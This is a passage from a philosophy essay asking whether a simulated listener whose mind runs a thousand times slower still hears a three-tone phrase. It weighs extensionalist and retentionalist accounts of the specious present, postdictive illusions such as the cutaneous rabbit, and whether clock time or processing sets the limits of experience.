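Uniform rescaling keeps order and ratios of duration by definition, and it keeps simultaneity because two events that both happened at time u now both happen at ku. If the listener at k = 1000 hears three equally long tones in succession, her experience has three equally long phases in succession, each lasting 150 seconds on the bench clock. Its structure matches that of its apparent objects as well as it did at the original speed. The naive view implies that any such experience she has will match in this way, but it doesn't guarantee that she has one.

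Absolute duration is different, because slowing stretches a phase of length d to kd. Phillips accepts, as anyone who holds the naive view has to, that if you experience an event as lasting two seconds, your experience must last two seconds. So if the slowed listener experiences the first tone as lasting 150 ms, her experience should last 150 ms, but by stipulation it lasts 150 seconds.

Phillips avoids the conflict by doubting that experience presents durations in absolute units. His argument in the thesis begins with size. Alice, who has led a normal life, wakes up either in a room where everything except her body has shrunk to a quarter of its usual size, or in an unchanged room with her body four times its usual size. She can't see which has happened. If vision presented sizes in metres, it would misrepresent them in at least one case, and it is hard to see what would determine which.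 Phillips thinks it simpler to say that she sees how large things are relative to her body, and sees this correctly in both cases.

The corresponding case for time is very close to uniform rescaling. A device records an hour of Rose's brain activity and later replays it in her brain within a few seconds. If the replay takes 3.6 seconds, k is 1/1000. Her thoughts and mental images speed up along with her perceptions, so she can't notice any change from the inside. To notice, she would need what Phillips calls a "meta-time", a further inner time against which to measure the whole of her conscious life, and he sees no reason to believe in one. He then imagines slowing Rose's thinking while her perception runs at its normal speed. She could tell that her thoughts were slow compared with the world, but not whether her thoughts had slowed or the world had sped up.

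Phillips concludes that experience presents durations only relative to one another and to the person's own stream of thought. (When people say that an accident seemed to last for ages, he attributes the judgement to how much it occupied their attention.) Uniform rescaling preserves all these relations, so the slowed listener can keep every match that the naive view requires.

The argument is weakest in its step from "Rose couldn't tell" to "her experience is the same". Mogensen describes two steady pains, one lasting one second and the other two seconds. If he is right that the longer pain is worse even though the sufferer couldn't tell them apart, the case is a counterexample to inferences of that form. Phillips's third claim commits him to disagreeing. He must say either that the sufferer is in a position to know that her pain is the longer one, or that its absolute length is not part of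 what it is like for her. Someone who finds Mogensen's verdict obvious will reject the third claim, and with it much of the support for the naive view.

Suppose instead that the doubt about absolute units is mistaken, and that the original listener hears each tone as lasting 150 ms. There are three possibilities for her slowed counterpart. First, she might still hear the tone as lasting 150 ms, in which case the naive view is false of slowed minds. Second, she might hear it as lasting 150 seconds, which restores the match. But she would still believe, say and show with her simulated stopwatch that the tone was short, so she would be systematically wrong about her own experience, contrary to the third and fourth claims. Third, she might have no experience of the tones. A naive theorist who accepts all four claims and thinks that slowed minds hear tunes as we do therefore has to share Phillips's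 doubt.

### What the simulated listener hears

Experience can take its timing from its objects only if it has objects, so a listener in a closed simulation, with no piano to hear and no air around her, cannot have experience that gets its timing this way.

Perhaps the tone is an event in the computer, the part of the computation that affects her simulated ears as vibrating air affects ours. This event is real, and at k = 1000 it lasts 150 seconds. The computer runs the simulated air and the simulated listener at the same speed, so her experience can inherit its timing from the tone just as it would in a concert hall.

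Or she may be hallucinating the tone. Phillips describes Rose's replayed hour as a massive hallucination whose apparent objects have the same structure as the things she originally saw. The naive view still applies, because it requires experience to match the apparent structure of its objects. But in a hallucination, experience does not inherit its structure from those objects. The same processing produces both, so it is hardly surprising that their structures match.

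Order and ratio match on either account, but absolute duration depends more on which account is right. Phillips considers a creature whose brain and surroundings both run extremely fast, and whose neural activity is just like Rose's during the replay. He finds it deeply implausible that such a creature would always be under an illusion about how long things last. If simulated tones are real events, a listener in a closed simulation at k = 1/1000 is almost exactly this creature. An experience that presented her tones as lasting 150 ms would always be wrong, since they last 0.15 ms.

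He doesn't regard this as decisive, because the duration that an experience presents might depend on the environment the subject is used to. This suggestion has an odd consequence for simulations. Two listeners could now be running at k = 1000, with processes that match step for step, though one has always run at that speed and the other ran at k = 1 until last night. The first learned about durations from slow clocks, so when she hears a tone as lasting "150 ms", she is correct, and the tone lasts 150 seconds on the bench clock. The second still has the old standard, so the same tone sounds to her as if it lasted a thousandth of its real length. Neither could notice the difference. If absolute durations were part of what experience is like, the third claim would rule out such a difference, so appealing to the subject's past doesn't give a naive theorist an easy way to keep absolute durations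 in experience.

### Stretches before instants

James's remark about successions of feelings is a problem for anyone who thinks extended experiences are built out of briefer ones. If none of the briefer ones presented any change, it would be hard to see how putting them together could produce an experience of change. Phillips replies that experience isn't built that way. He holds that stretches of experience lasting about half a second are more basic than the instants within them, and that what is true of someone's experience at an instant is true because of the stretch containing that instant. He takes the half-second figure from Dainton, and thinks Dainton's extensionalism has to be understood this way, although Dainton doesn't explicitly say so.

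A batsman, for example, might watch the ball travel from one end of the wicket to the other over half a second. Halfway through, he is experiencing the ball's motion because that instant falls within a longer period over which he has an experience of it, though he doesn't have such an experience at the instant itself.

Many ordinary descriptions apply to something because of what surrounds it. In the thesis, Phillips borrows an example from the philosopher Barry Taylor: a sultana isn't a lump of fruitcake, but the space it occupies inside a fruitcake is full of fruitcake, because of the cake around it. Similarly, too little happens during a single footfall to make it walking rather than running, and it counts as part of a run because of the other strides.

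The comparison with walking suggests how long the basic stretches of a slowed mind would last, though Phillips doesn't apply it to one. How long someone must move for her movement to count as walking depends on what has to happen in that time. If we slowed a walker by a factor of a thousand, each stride would take a thousand times as long, and so would the shortest stretch of walking. If experience is like walking in this respect, the basic stretch at k = 1000 lasts about 500 seconds, long enough to include the whole 450-second phrase. The thesis also treats the length of the basic stretch as an empirical discovery about people, supported by experiments on perception, and estimates it only roughly, at perhaps several hundred milliseconds.

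### The cutaneous rabbit

In these experiments, a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one, an effect psychologists call postdictive. In the cutaneous rabbit, which Geldard and Sherrick reported in 1972, a subject receives fifteen taps on the arm in rapid succession, each lasting 2 ms. The first five are at the wrist, the next five 10 cm closer to the elbow, and the last five another 10 cm up. Subjects feel the taps spaced fairly evenly along the arm, as if something were hopping up it. The illusion occurs only when the gaps between taps are under 200 ms, and it works best at 40 to 60 ms.

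People who receive only the first five taps feel them all at the wrist. So where someone feels the second tap depends on later taps. If the gaps are 60 ms, the sixth tap, the first away from the wrist, comes about 240 ms after the second.

Rick Grush thinks the subject feels the second tap at the wrist just after it happens. On his view, by the fifth tap she has forgotten this and has a new perceptual state in which the second tap was a little further up. Dennett and his co-author Marcel Kinsbourne call such accounts Orwellian, because the record of the past gets rewritten. Dainton prefers what they call a Stalinesque account, after show trials in which the evidence was fabricated in advance. On this account, experience lags behind the taps by about a hundred milliseconds, and the subject feels the second tap only once, in the wrong place.

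Phillips prefers Dainton's account to Grush's because a delay is compatible with the naive view and Grush's account isn't. But the delay would have to be more than 300 ms to explain the full range of postdictive effects, and Dennett says there is abundant evidence that people can respond consciously almost as fast as is physically possible. Phillips considers it controversial whether there is conclusive evidence of this, but would rather not depend on a delay.

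Phillips argues that both accounts unnecessarily assume that what the subject feels just after the second tap can't depend on what she feels later. It can if the basic facts about experience are facts about stretches of experience. When there are only five taps, the basic fact is that she feels a series of taps at her wrist over several hundred milliseconds, and when there are fifteen, it is that she feels a series that moves up her arm. The moment just after the second tap belongs to a different experience in each trial, so we have no reason to expect her to feel the same thing at that moment in both, and no need to suppose that an experience was delayed or forgotten.

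### Four minutes later

Suppose a simulated experimenter gives the slowed listener the same fifteen taps. At k = 1000, each tap lasts 2 seconds, the taps come a minute apart, and the sixth tap comes four minutes after the second.

The three accounts differ more clearly at this speed, especially if someone switches the machine off for good two minutes after the second tap. By then she has received the third and fourth taps, both at the wrist.

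| Account | The second tap, if the machine keeps running | The second tap, if the machine stops after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Grush: felt, then forgotten | Felt at the wrist, then replaced some minutes later by a perceptual state that places it further up | Felt at the wrist |
| Dainton: delay, here at least four minutes | Felt once, a little above the wrist, minutes after it happens | Never felt |
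| Phillips: stretches before instants | Felt a little above the wrist, with no need for a delay | Probably felt at the wrist |

The last entry is an extrapolation. Phillips says that the subject would have felt the wrist taps in the right place if no others had followed. But in that case she goes on to feel that nothing more is happening on her arm, whereas switching off the machine ends her experience. The natural extension of his view is that her final stretch of experience contains only taps at the wrist, so she felt them there.

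Suppose the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the machine running. The machine goes through exactly the same states before the toss either way. Yet if the coin lands heads and the machine keeps running, the listener has been feeling taps move up her arm for the past two minutes, and if it lands tails, she has been feeling them at her wrist. The toss seems to affect an experience that is already under way.

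Visual masking raises the same problem more starkly. An experimenter shows a disc for 10 ms and, 70 ms after the disc first appears, a ring that fits closely around where the disc was. Subjects say they saw only the ring, though they would have seen the disc if it had appeared alone. At k = 1000, the disc stays in view for ten seconds and the ring appears a minute after the disc has gone. If the account is right, whether the listener is seeing the disc during those ten seconds depends on what appears on the simulated screen a minute later.

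In his thesis, Phillips replies to the charge that this requires backward causation. A runner who has taken one step out of her front door hasn't yet run anywhere, but she may have started running, depending on what she does next. Her later strides make it true that the first step was the beginning of a run, without acting on that step. Similarly, someone can be in the middle of experiencing taps moving up her arm before she has experienced them doing so. Causation limits only what she has experienced, because she can't have experienced the taps moving until her brain has processed information about the later ones.

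Phillips adds that if the future is open, there may be no fact yet about what she is experiencing, although there will be one later. The matter would stay open for a quarter of a second for ordinary people and for four minutes for the slowed listener. Just before the coin toss, an engineer with a complete record of the machine's states could say that there was still no fact about where the listener had felt a tap two minutes earlier.

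This is hard to accept, but slowing the listener doesn't add a new difficulty. It mainly makes the dependence on later taps harder to dismiss as too brief to matter. The machine does the same amount of processing between the second tap and the sixth at every speed, and the later taps contribute to her experience in the same way. Someone who accepts a dependence that spans 240 ms at the original speed can reject one that spans four minutes at k = 1000 only by assuming that bench time matters in its own right.

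### The objection from dependence on the future

In *Experience and Time*, a paper with the same title as the thesis, David Builes and Michele Impagnatiello object to this kind of dependence when it concerns whether someone is conscious at all. They imagine that you are looking at a red wall at noon while an exact duplicate of you looks at an identical wall in another room. Just after noon, a bomb destroys the duplicate and his room. They think the duplicate was clearly conscious at noon. Nothing unusual had happened in his room by then, so if you were conscious at noon and he wasn't, the difference would be entirely due to what happened afterwards. They also imagine that a quantum event with a probability of one half determines whether the bomb goes off. If the duplicate's consciousness at noon depended on the explosion, there would be an objective chance of one half that he was conscious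 then, and they don't think that someone's present consciousness can be a matter of chance.

They turn this into an argument against extended basic experiences. A basic experience, in their sense, is one that a person doesn't have by having other experiences. The argument has two premises:

- Every basic experience lasts at least some minimum time L.
- If someone is conscious at time t, at least one experience that makes her conscious then doesn't extend beyond t.

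If you are conscious at t, the second premise implies that you are having an experience that doesn't extend beyond t. The first premise implies that this experience has lasted at least L, so you were also conscious at t − L. The same reasoning shows that you were conscious at t − 2L, and at t − NL for every whole number N. You have therefore been conscious forever, which is absurd.

Builes and Impagnatiello argue that the reasoning doesn't depend on a vague word, as the paradox of removing grains one by one from a heap of sand does, because L can be tiny. Even half the Planck time would do, and anyone who believes in a minimum duration should agree that experiences last at least that long. They keep the second premise and reject the first, holding that basic experiences are instantaneous.

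An extensionalist can first reply that the second premise has to fail only during the first L of a stream of consciousness, when no experience has yet had time to finish. If experiences overlap, as Foster and Dainton think, your consciousness at noon may belong both to an experience that ends at noon and to one that continues past it. Builes and Impagnatiello accept that this double dependence is harmless. The duplicate was awake before noon, so an experience ending at noon can make him conscious then, whether or not the bomb goes off.

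For people, this means about the first half second after waking. The extensionalist must say that someone who dies in that half second was never conscious during it, but would have been conscious from the start if she had lived. At k = 1000, if L scales with the slowdown, the period is more than eight minutes. On this view, an operator could start a new mind and switch it off after seven minutes without anyone having been conscious, even though someone would have been conscious from the start if the mind had run for two more minutes.

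The best defence of this is again the comparison with running. Someone struck by lightning during her first footfall hasn't run, although that footfall would have been part of a run if she had kept going. In seven minutes the slowed mind does only 420 ms' worth of ordinary processing, even though seven minutes sounds like ample time for an experience. An extensionalist who accepts the consequence for a person therefore has no further reason to resist it for a slowed mind. The quantum version of the objection remains uncomfortable at both speeds, because for a short time it really would be a matter of chance whether someone was already conscious.

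However, Phillips's account of the rabbit extends the problem beyond the start of a stream. The appeal to overlap assumes that the experience ending at a given moment is the same whatever happens next. But in the coin toss, the stretch of experience that ends at the toss contains taps at the wrist if the machine stops, and taps moving up the arm if it continues. Builes and Impagnatiello anticipate a reply on which you and your duplicate are both conscious at noon but have different experiences up to then. They answer that this would still make earlier experience depend on later events, and would violate a principle they find plausible, that physical duplicates over an interval have the same experiences during it.

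Phillips could reject the principle, since two runners can make the same movements for a tenth of a second while only one of them is running. How plausible this is depends on what consciousness is. Builes and Impagnatiello say that a property such as being five minutes from take-off obviously depends on the future, but that fundamental properties such as mass and charge plausibly don't. They advise anyone who wants to keep extended basic experiences to treat consciousness as a higher-level biological phenomenon, like digestion. An extensionalist who thinks that consciousness is fundamental would do better to return to Dainton's delay, at least for the rabbit. The naive view permits a delay, which gives the operator's question a definite answer. If the machine stops two minutes after the second tap, the listener never feels that tap. The extensionalist would then have to explain how people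 seem to respond consciously in less time than the delay.

The instantaneous view faces a problem too, as Builes and Impagnatiello acknowledge. The brain activity behind an experience seems to take time, since a neuron can't fire in an instant. They call this perhaps the strongest objection to their position, and reply that neuroscience may so far have found only approximate correlates of basic experiences. They also need to explain how people hear tunes if every basic experience is instantaneous, and for this they rely mainly on retentionalism.

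## Retentionalism: a brief experience of a longer stretch

Retentionalism can help Builes and Impagnatiello because it lets a single brief state present all three tones. If the length of the state and the length of the stretch it presents are independent, a mind running a thousand times slower could still hear tunes without any single experience lasting minutes. Whether they are independent depends on how a brief state can present a past tone, which retentionalists have often left vague.

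### Retention and memory

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that the senses are confined to the present instant, so we can discern motion only with the help of memory. Hoerl calls this the memory theory in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*. Husserl attributed a similar view to Franz Brentano and developed his own account of retention in response.

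C. D. Broad pointed out in 1923 that we see the second hand of a watch moving, but only notice that the hour hand has moved. As Hoerl explains, the memory theory can't account for this contrast, because in both cases the observer is aware of where the hand is and where it was, and the theory allows only one way to combine the two. Husserl concluded that people are aware of the past in two ways. They can remember something that has left experience, and they can retain what has just passed as part of perceiving.

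Husserl also argued that memory can't explain our ability to experience things as going on over time, because it presupposes that ability. Someone who remembers a plane accelerating before take-off remembers something she experienced in this way, so she already had the ability. Hoerl replies that Husserl must then explain why retention doesn't face a similar problem, and that a defender of the memory theory might be able to use the same explanation.

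Dainton complains that Husserl stipulates that retentions have exactly the properties he needs, without explaining how anything comes to have them. Hoerl thinks the complaint has some justification. The missing explanation matters more for a slowed mind than for an ordinary one. We know that ordinary people hear tunes, so a retentionalist can assume that something in them functions as retention. To know whether the slowed listener hears tunes too, we need to know what retention depends on.

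### A short state with a long content

Viera's *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* describes two devices that Susan could use to keep track of two events she can't observe. One sounds a tone for each event, and the tones stand in the same temporal relation as the events. The other shows her two lights. One light is blue or green, depending on which event came first, and the other is a shade between yellow and red, depending on the delay. Susan learns the same thing from either device, and nobody could tell from her behaviour which one she was using. But if the events are a minute apart, the tones take a minute, while she can read the lights at a glance.

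Extensionalists think experience works like the tones, and retentionalists think it works like the lights. Representational theories of consciousness make retentionalism attractive. Michael Tye, a leading defender of such theories, holds that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. On this view, hearing Re follow Do is being in a state that represents Re as following Do, and the state's duration matters only if it affects what the state represents. Phillips's argument from introspection would rule this out, but *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* argues that his argument fails and that an experience's duration can at least coherently differ from the duration it seems to present.

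### Grush's running estimates

Rick Grush has a more definite account of how a brain might do this. In *Internal models and the construction of time* (2005), he argued that a brain's model of the world need not represent time merely by changing in step with events. In his trajectory estimation model, the perceptual system instead estimates a whole stretch of events at once, from about 100 ms before the present to about 100 ms after it, so each estimate includes a short forecast. The system constructs each estimate afresh, using the previous one as an important input, and may revise earlier estimates.

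If a light flashes on the left of a dark screen and another flashes on the right 100 ms later, people see a single light moving across. Halfway through the interval, the natural estimate is that a light flashed and the screen went dark. Once information about the second flash arrives, the estimate of that same period is that a light was crossing the middle of the screen. On Grush's account, the new estimate replaces the old one and the person doesn't remember the dark screen. A system that waited for the second flash before producing any experience would reach the same estimate, but all its experience would be delayed.

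As with the taps on the arm, whether an operator lets the machine keep running doesn't affect what a slowed viewer sees before the second flash.

In *On the temporal character of temporal experience, its scale non-invariance*, Grush (2016) restricts the model to periods of up to about 200 ms. He thinks that within such a period, experience presents events only as earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, and that it presents them as past, present or future only over longer stretches.

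His argument concerns signal delays. Imagine a neuron that fires only when signals from two parts of the retina reach it together, so its firing indicates that two stimuli were simultaneous. If the firing means "these happened together", it remains true however late it reaches other parts of the brain. If it meant "these are happening now", it would be out of date before any of them received it, and each would have to correct for a different delay. The past-tense message is helpful for a slowed mind, in which a delay of 10 ms becomes 10 seconds.

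However, the three tones last 450 ms, more than twice as long as one estimate covers. An estimate can present one tone giving way to the next, but not the whole phrase. For longer stretches Grush favours a more standard retentionalism, though he doesn't argue for it in that paper, and he leaves open combining his model with extensionalism at that scale. On such a hybrid view, if co-consciousness had a fixed reach of half a second on the bench clock, the listener at k = 1000 might hear each tone give way to the next, because one estimate can represent that, but never hear the three tones as a tune.

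Some evidence also suggests that perception retains the past only briefly. *Temporal experiences without the specious present* (Arstila, 2017) describes experiments in which Vincent Di Lollo showed people twenty-four of the twenty-five dots in a five-by-five grid and asked which was missing. Twelve dots appeared for 10 to 200 ms, followed by a blank screen for 10 ms and then the other twelve dots for 10 ms. People made almost no mistakes when the first twelve dots lasted 80 ms or less. Beyond that their performance fell quickly, and at 120 ms nearly 80% of the dots they wrongly identified as missing were among the first twelve. Di Lollo concluded that a stimulus is available to perception for roughly 100 ms from its onset, so a display that has already lasted that long is lost as soon as it goes off.

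Arstila infers that experience doesn't include the just-past in any significant way. A retentionalist can reply that people need to see all the dots as present to do the task, and that retention presents the earlier ones as past. I don't think this fully answers him, because someone directly aware of the earlier dots, even as past, should presumably be able to work out which position had stayed empty. The result fits better with Grush's estimates, which reach back only about 100 ms, than with retention lasting half a second.

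### Lee's atomism

Grush allows that his states may take a little time, so long as that time doesn't explain their content. Geoffrey Lee argues that all experiences must take time. According to a report by Connolly, Arsenault and colleagues on a 2013 workshop in Toronto, Lee holds that any physicalist about consciousness should accept that an experience has the same timing as the neural process that realizes it. Those processes take time, so experiences do too. The argument applies equally to seeing a patch of red and hearing a tune, so it doesn't favour any particular account of how people experience change.

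Extensionalism also requires that the parts of the experience correspond to the parts of the phrase, and that this correspondence help explain why the listener hears a phrase. Lee assesses several ideas of this kind in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014). He grants that it is introspectively plausible that temporal experiences are extended processes whose structure mirrors that of the apparent events, and that time in experience represents time. But he argues that these ideas, when made precise, are inconsistent with how the brain represents time, and that the evidence supports temporally unstructured atoms of experience.

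Part of his case is that a single neural event can represent a succession. Suppose signals from one part of the retina take 20 ms longer to reach our neuron than signals from another part. The two signals then arrive together only if the stimulus on the slower path came 20 ms earlier. The neuron's firing indicates that one stimulus followed the other, but no part of the firing stands for the earlier stimulus. If we slow everything in a closed simulation by a factor of a thousand, the difference in travel time and the gap between the stimuli both become 20 seconds, and the neuron still fires.

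Lee also gives what he calls the trace integration argument. Prosser (2017) mentions a similar point in *Rethinking the Specious Present*: before someone can report that a light changed from red to green, a trace of the red must last long enough to influence her report. The brain must therefore hold information about both colours at about the same time. As far as I can reconstruct it, Lee thinks that the state in which the brain combines the traces can already represent the whole succession, so the timing of the earlier processing explains nothing further.

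Connolly and colleagues doubt that we can tell which neural events realize an experience and which are only its causes or effects. The brain might combine the traces after the experience has happened, and then extensionalism could still be true of the experience. Slowing the listener would make the process easier to watch but wouldn't settle the question. An engineer at k = 1000 could see a trace of the first tone persist for minutes until the third tone's trace joined it. The engineer still might not know whether the listener had been hearing the phrase all along or heard it only once the traces were combined.

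Viera thinks the question has no single answer, because separate mechanisms underlie different kinds of temporal experience and only some of them mirror what they represent. If he is right, and the mirroring mechanisms have a fixed reach in seconds, a slowed mind might lose some kinds of temporal experience and keep others.

### The phrase at a thousandth of the speed

Suppose that at each moment the listener's experience presents the last 500 ms. The phrase takes 450 ms, so her experience presents all three tones together for 50 ms, from the end of the third tone until the start of the first drops out of range. At k = 1000, this period begins seven and a half minutes after the first tone starts and lasts 50 seconds.

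Neither the first tone nor the hearing of it has to continue during those 50 seconds. The listener only needs to be in a state that represents the tone. If a state's content depends on what normally causes it and what it goes on to cause, then uniform rescaling doesn't change the content, because it preserves causal relations. In that case, she has an experience as of the whole phrase at any k. Lee's atomism leads to the same result. Each experience takes a thousand times longer to occur but still has no briefer experiences as parts that explain its content.

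The retentionalist needs to assume less than Dainton to explain unity in a slowed mind, since Dainton has to add that the reach of co-consciousness lengthens as the mind slows. But the retentionalist must still assume that a trace's age in seconds doesn't determine whether it is a retention. Someone could hold that a trace counts as a retention only while it is less than a second old by an external clock, and then the slowed listener would merely remember the first tone by the time she heard the third. This restriction looks unmotivated if roles are what matter, because nothing the trace does inside her depends on its age in seconds.

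Arstila (2023), in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, raises a problem that applies at every speed. He argues that having both Do and Re within one experience isn't sufficient for hearing Re follow Do, and that a specious present could at most supply material for further processes that produce the experience of succession. People would then experience the notes before they experienced one following the other, which he finds introspectively implausible. If the further processing took 30 ms at normal speed, the slowed listener would experience all three tones for 30 seconds before she heard them as a sequence. A retentionalist will want to say that the succession is already part of the content, as it seems to be for Lee's neuron, so there is no second stage to cause a delay.

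### What makes a retained tone "150 ms ago"

We can't tell how long a listener hears three tones as lasting just from the order in which she hears them. For a retentionalist, something else has to make her experience represent a stretch of half a second rather than 500 seconds.

Viera divides theories of content into two groups. On some, a state's content depends on properties of the state itself, as a paint swatch represents a colour by being that colour. A retentionalist can't easily use this idea for duration, because a state that represents 150 ms by lasting 150 ms is just what extensionalists believe in. On other theories, content depends on how the state relates to the world. Viera's main example is Fred Dretske's theory, on which a state r carries the information that s is F if and only if, given background conditions B,

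P(s is F | r, B) = 1 and P(s is F | B) < 1.

A car's fuel gauge carries information about the tank because, given how the two are connected, the reading leaves no doubt about the level.

Let r be the state of the listener's simulated brain when a tone began 150 ms ago by the simulated clock. If the background conditions include a machine running at its original speed, r guarantees that the tone also began 150 ms ago by the bench clock, but if the machine runs at k = 1000, r guarantees that the tone began 150 seconds ago by that clock. So if we measure what r tracks in bench seconds, r's content changes with the machine's speed, although nothing inside the simulation differs.

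Now suppose an operator chooses between the two speeds by tossing a coin, and the background conditions don't settle the outcome. Given r, the probability that the tone began 150 ms ago is one half, and so is the probability that it began 150 seconds ago, so r carries neither piece of information. It still carries the information that the tone began 150 ms ago by the simulated clock, and that the next tone is just starting. Dretske's definition allows a state to carry information about both bench time and simulated time, so it doesn't by itself explain why experience should present one of them.

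Teleological theories hold that a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to indicate. If the simulation is a copy of a human brain, its states presumably inherit their content from a human past, and r means "150 ms ago" at every speed. If the simulated tones are real events, the slowed listener then has the kind of permanent illusion about duration that Phillips finds implausible. Retentionalists can accept this illusion more easily, because they don't need experience to last as long as it seems to, but it is still odd that a difference in ancestry should change how long a tone seems to last.

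A role theory avoids the problem if the role lies inside the simulation. The trace of the first tone lets the listener anticipate when the next one will come and tap along. It does this by being in the right ratio to her other processes, and no process in her uses the duration measured by the bench clock. On this theory, she hears the first tone as lasting as long as the second and one third as long as the phrase, and there is no further fact about how many seconds she hears it as lasting.

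| What fixes the length | How she hears the first tone at k = 1000 | Is that accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes, measured on the bench clock | 150 s long | Yes |
| Selection in a human past | 150 ms long | No, by a factor of 1000 |
| Role inside the simulation | As long as each of the others | Yes |

On all three theories, she can hear the phrase as a phrase. A retentionalist treats what joins the tones and what fixes their apparent length as separate questions. An extensionalist who thinks that an experience must last exactly as long as it seems to will find them harder to separate.

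I think the role theory serves the retentionalist best, because it explains why the listener can use what she retains without giving a duration in seconds that nothing in her could register. Its drawback is that if experience presents only ratios, "the specious present covers half a second" is no longer a complete description of anyone's content, including ours. It would have to mean something like "it covers as much of the listener's processing as normally takes half a second". Grush's case for tenseless content doesn't solve this problem. A signal meaning "these were simultaneous" stays true whatever the delay, but he also thinks that a perceptual state represents its earliest and latest events as about 200 ms apart, and whether that is true depends on which clock we use.

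The case is different for a mind that acts on the ordinary world. To catch a falling vase, in Grush's example, the hand must arrive suitably ahead of the vase. A slowed mind controlling a robot arm in an ordinary room would be late every time. Its states might then count as misrepresenting seconds, because tracking seconds in the room would be part of their function.

### Can an instant carry the phrase?

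A simulation on a digital computer stays in each state for a while before moving to the next. At k = 1000, each state lasts a thousand times longer than at the original speed. If a retentional experience can be instantaneous, one might think any moment within such a state could contain an experience of the whole phrase.

*Content* at an instant poses no special difficulty. A fuel gauge can read half full at noon without anything happening to the needle then, because the reading depends on how the gauge connects to the tank. Prosser makes a similar point about motion, that a ball can be moving at an instant, though only because it is in other places at other times. A momentary state could likewise represent three past tones because of how it came about and what normally follows from it.

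Consciousness at an instant is more doubtful. Treanor argues that if conscious experiences exist at every moment of a period, rather than only over the period as a whole, they can't be identical to physical processes. So a retentionalist who thinks experiences are processes in a brain or computer has reason to agree with Lee that they take time.

Suppose that the process realizing an experience takes 20 ms at the original speed, and so 20 seconds at k = 1000. If the process only has to run its course, clock time doesn't affect whether the experience occurs. If it must instead last at least 20 ms on the bench clock, the slowed listener still has experiences, since her processes last a thousand times longer than the minimum. But at k = 1/1000 the process takes 0.02 ms, so the sped-up listener would have no experiences at all, even though she talked about the tune like anyone else. Under Dainton's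 theory with a fixed reach, by contrast, slowing destroyed the phrase.

Slowing would be a problem for a listener only if the process had a maximum length in seconds, for instance because traces had to combine within a fixed time to produce an experience. Lee's claim that an experience has the timing of its realizer implies no such limit.

### More experiences, or the same ones for longer?

Dainton objects that retentionalism implies far too much experience. If each experience presents a second of change and there are a hundred of them every second, then a person experiences more than a minute of change per second. Grush accepts the arithmetic for his own model. If a new estimate covering 200 ms appears every 20 ms, the fifty estimates in each second together present ten seconds of events.

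He denies that this is a problem. A machine resurfacing an ice rink of 1580 square metres drives in overlapping loops and may cover 1896 square metres, but the rink is no bigger. Someone looking at a one-metre oak board sees a metre of oak with each eye, but not two metres of oak. In the same way, each moment of the music occurs in several estimates, but the listener hears it as one moment. If we count the experiencing rather than its content, fifty estimates of 20 ms each add up to one second. I find this a convincing reply to the charge of absurdity, provided that the listener takes in each stretch all at once. If she had to live through each one from start to finish, there really would be extra experience.

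The same numbers show what happens to the count when we change the speed.

| | k = 1/1000 | k = 1 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long each estimate lasts | 0.02 ms | 20 ms | 20 s |
| New estimates per second on the bench clock | 50,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
| New estimates during the three tones | about 22 | about 22 | about 22 |
| Experiencing per second on the bench clock | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |

On Grush's model, the slowed listener has the same experiences as before, but each lasts longer. If we say that every estimate still presents 200 ms, then each experience lasts 20 seconds at k = 1000, and at any k above 10 it lasts longer than the stretch it presents. "A brief experience of a longer stretch" would then describe retentionalism poorly, but the theory would survive, because its central claim is that the length of an experience doesn't explain the length of the stretch it presents.

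If there is an instantaneous experience at every moment, a retentionalist can't appeal to the number of experiences to argue that the slowed listener has more experience than the original. A period of 450 seconds contains no more instants than one of 450 ms, since we can pair them off one to one, just as Mogensen pairs the moments of his two pains. The retentionalist would have to measure how long the experiencing goes on, and decide which clock to measure it by.

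### Without a specious present

Some philosophers think that experience doesn't present stretches of time at all, so on their view there is no single experience of a whole phrase for slowing to break up. Chuard, whose *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts* (2011) attacks the extensional model, has to explain only why the slowed listener believes that she heard a tune, and her memories and judgements are the same at every speed. *Atomism and the Contents of Experience* (2014) defends a similar snapshot view called "diachronic perceptual atomism", which is not Lee's atomism. Prosser and Arstila think that we do experience motion, but that a snapshot can include it, since an object can have a velocity at an instant. In the waterfall illusion, after watching falling water for a while, people see stationary things as moving although their positions don't seem to change. A slowed mind raises the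 same question about velocity as about duration. A simulated ball that covers a metre in a simulated second takes a thousand seconds on the bench clock, and something must determine which speed she sees. Prosser uses a short-term memory buffer to explain how we experience sudden changes, such as a light turning from red to green. He also suspects that there may be no fact about whether the cinematic, retentional or extensional model is right, because they agree on how the brain processes information and introspection can't tell them apart. If so, there is no fact about whether the slowed listener has one experience of the phrase or several, and there was none at the original speed either. Arstila attributes motion, change and succession to separate mechanisms, each with its own time limits, so he has no single length to scale. He would have to ask of each mechanism whether its limit is a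 number of milliseconds or an amount of processing.

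## Whether clock time or the process sets the length of the specious present

Anyone who believes in a specious present has to choose whether a number of seconds or an amount of processing limits its length, as Arstila does for his separate mechanisms. The dispute between extensionalists and retentionalists doesn't settle the choice, because both views are compatible with either limit.

| | Seconds set the length | The process sets the length |
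|---|---|---|
| Extensionalist | Two experiences are co-conscious only if an ideal clock beside the subject shows at most, say, half a second between them | Two experiences are co-conscious only if at most a certain amount of the mind's processing separates them |
| Retentionalist | A trace of a past note is a retention until it is half a second old | A trace of a past note is a retention for as long as it plays a retention's part in the mind |

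An extensionalist and a retentionalist who both think the process sets the length of the specious present can agree that a uniformly slowed listener still hears a phrase, though they disagree about what hearing it consists in. If one extensionalist thinks clock time sets the length and another thinks the process does, they agree about what hearing a phrase is but disagree about whether she hears it.

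A remark of Lee's suggests that the answer might depend on what kind of duration experience presents. In describing the extensional view, which he rejects, he says that experiences may be unified only over fairly short periods, corresponding to the longest duration that a single experience can present. If unity and content have the same limit, and experience presents durations only relative to one another, as Phillips thinks, then there is no presented number of seconds for the limit to match.

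### The two hypotheses

The fixed and scaling reaches of co-consciousness are special cases of two hypotheses that apply to any theory of the specious present. Let u₁ and u₂ be the times, on the simulated clock, of two moments in the listener's stream of consciousness.

On the clock hypothesis, there is a constant T, measured in seconds and the same for every conscious being, and the two moments can belong to one specious present only if

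k·|u₁ − u₂| ≤ T.

T would appear in a law of nature connecting physical processes with experience, much as the speed of light appears in the laws of physics.

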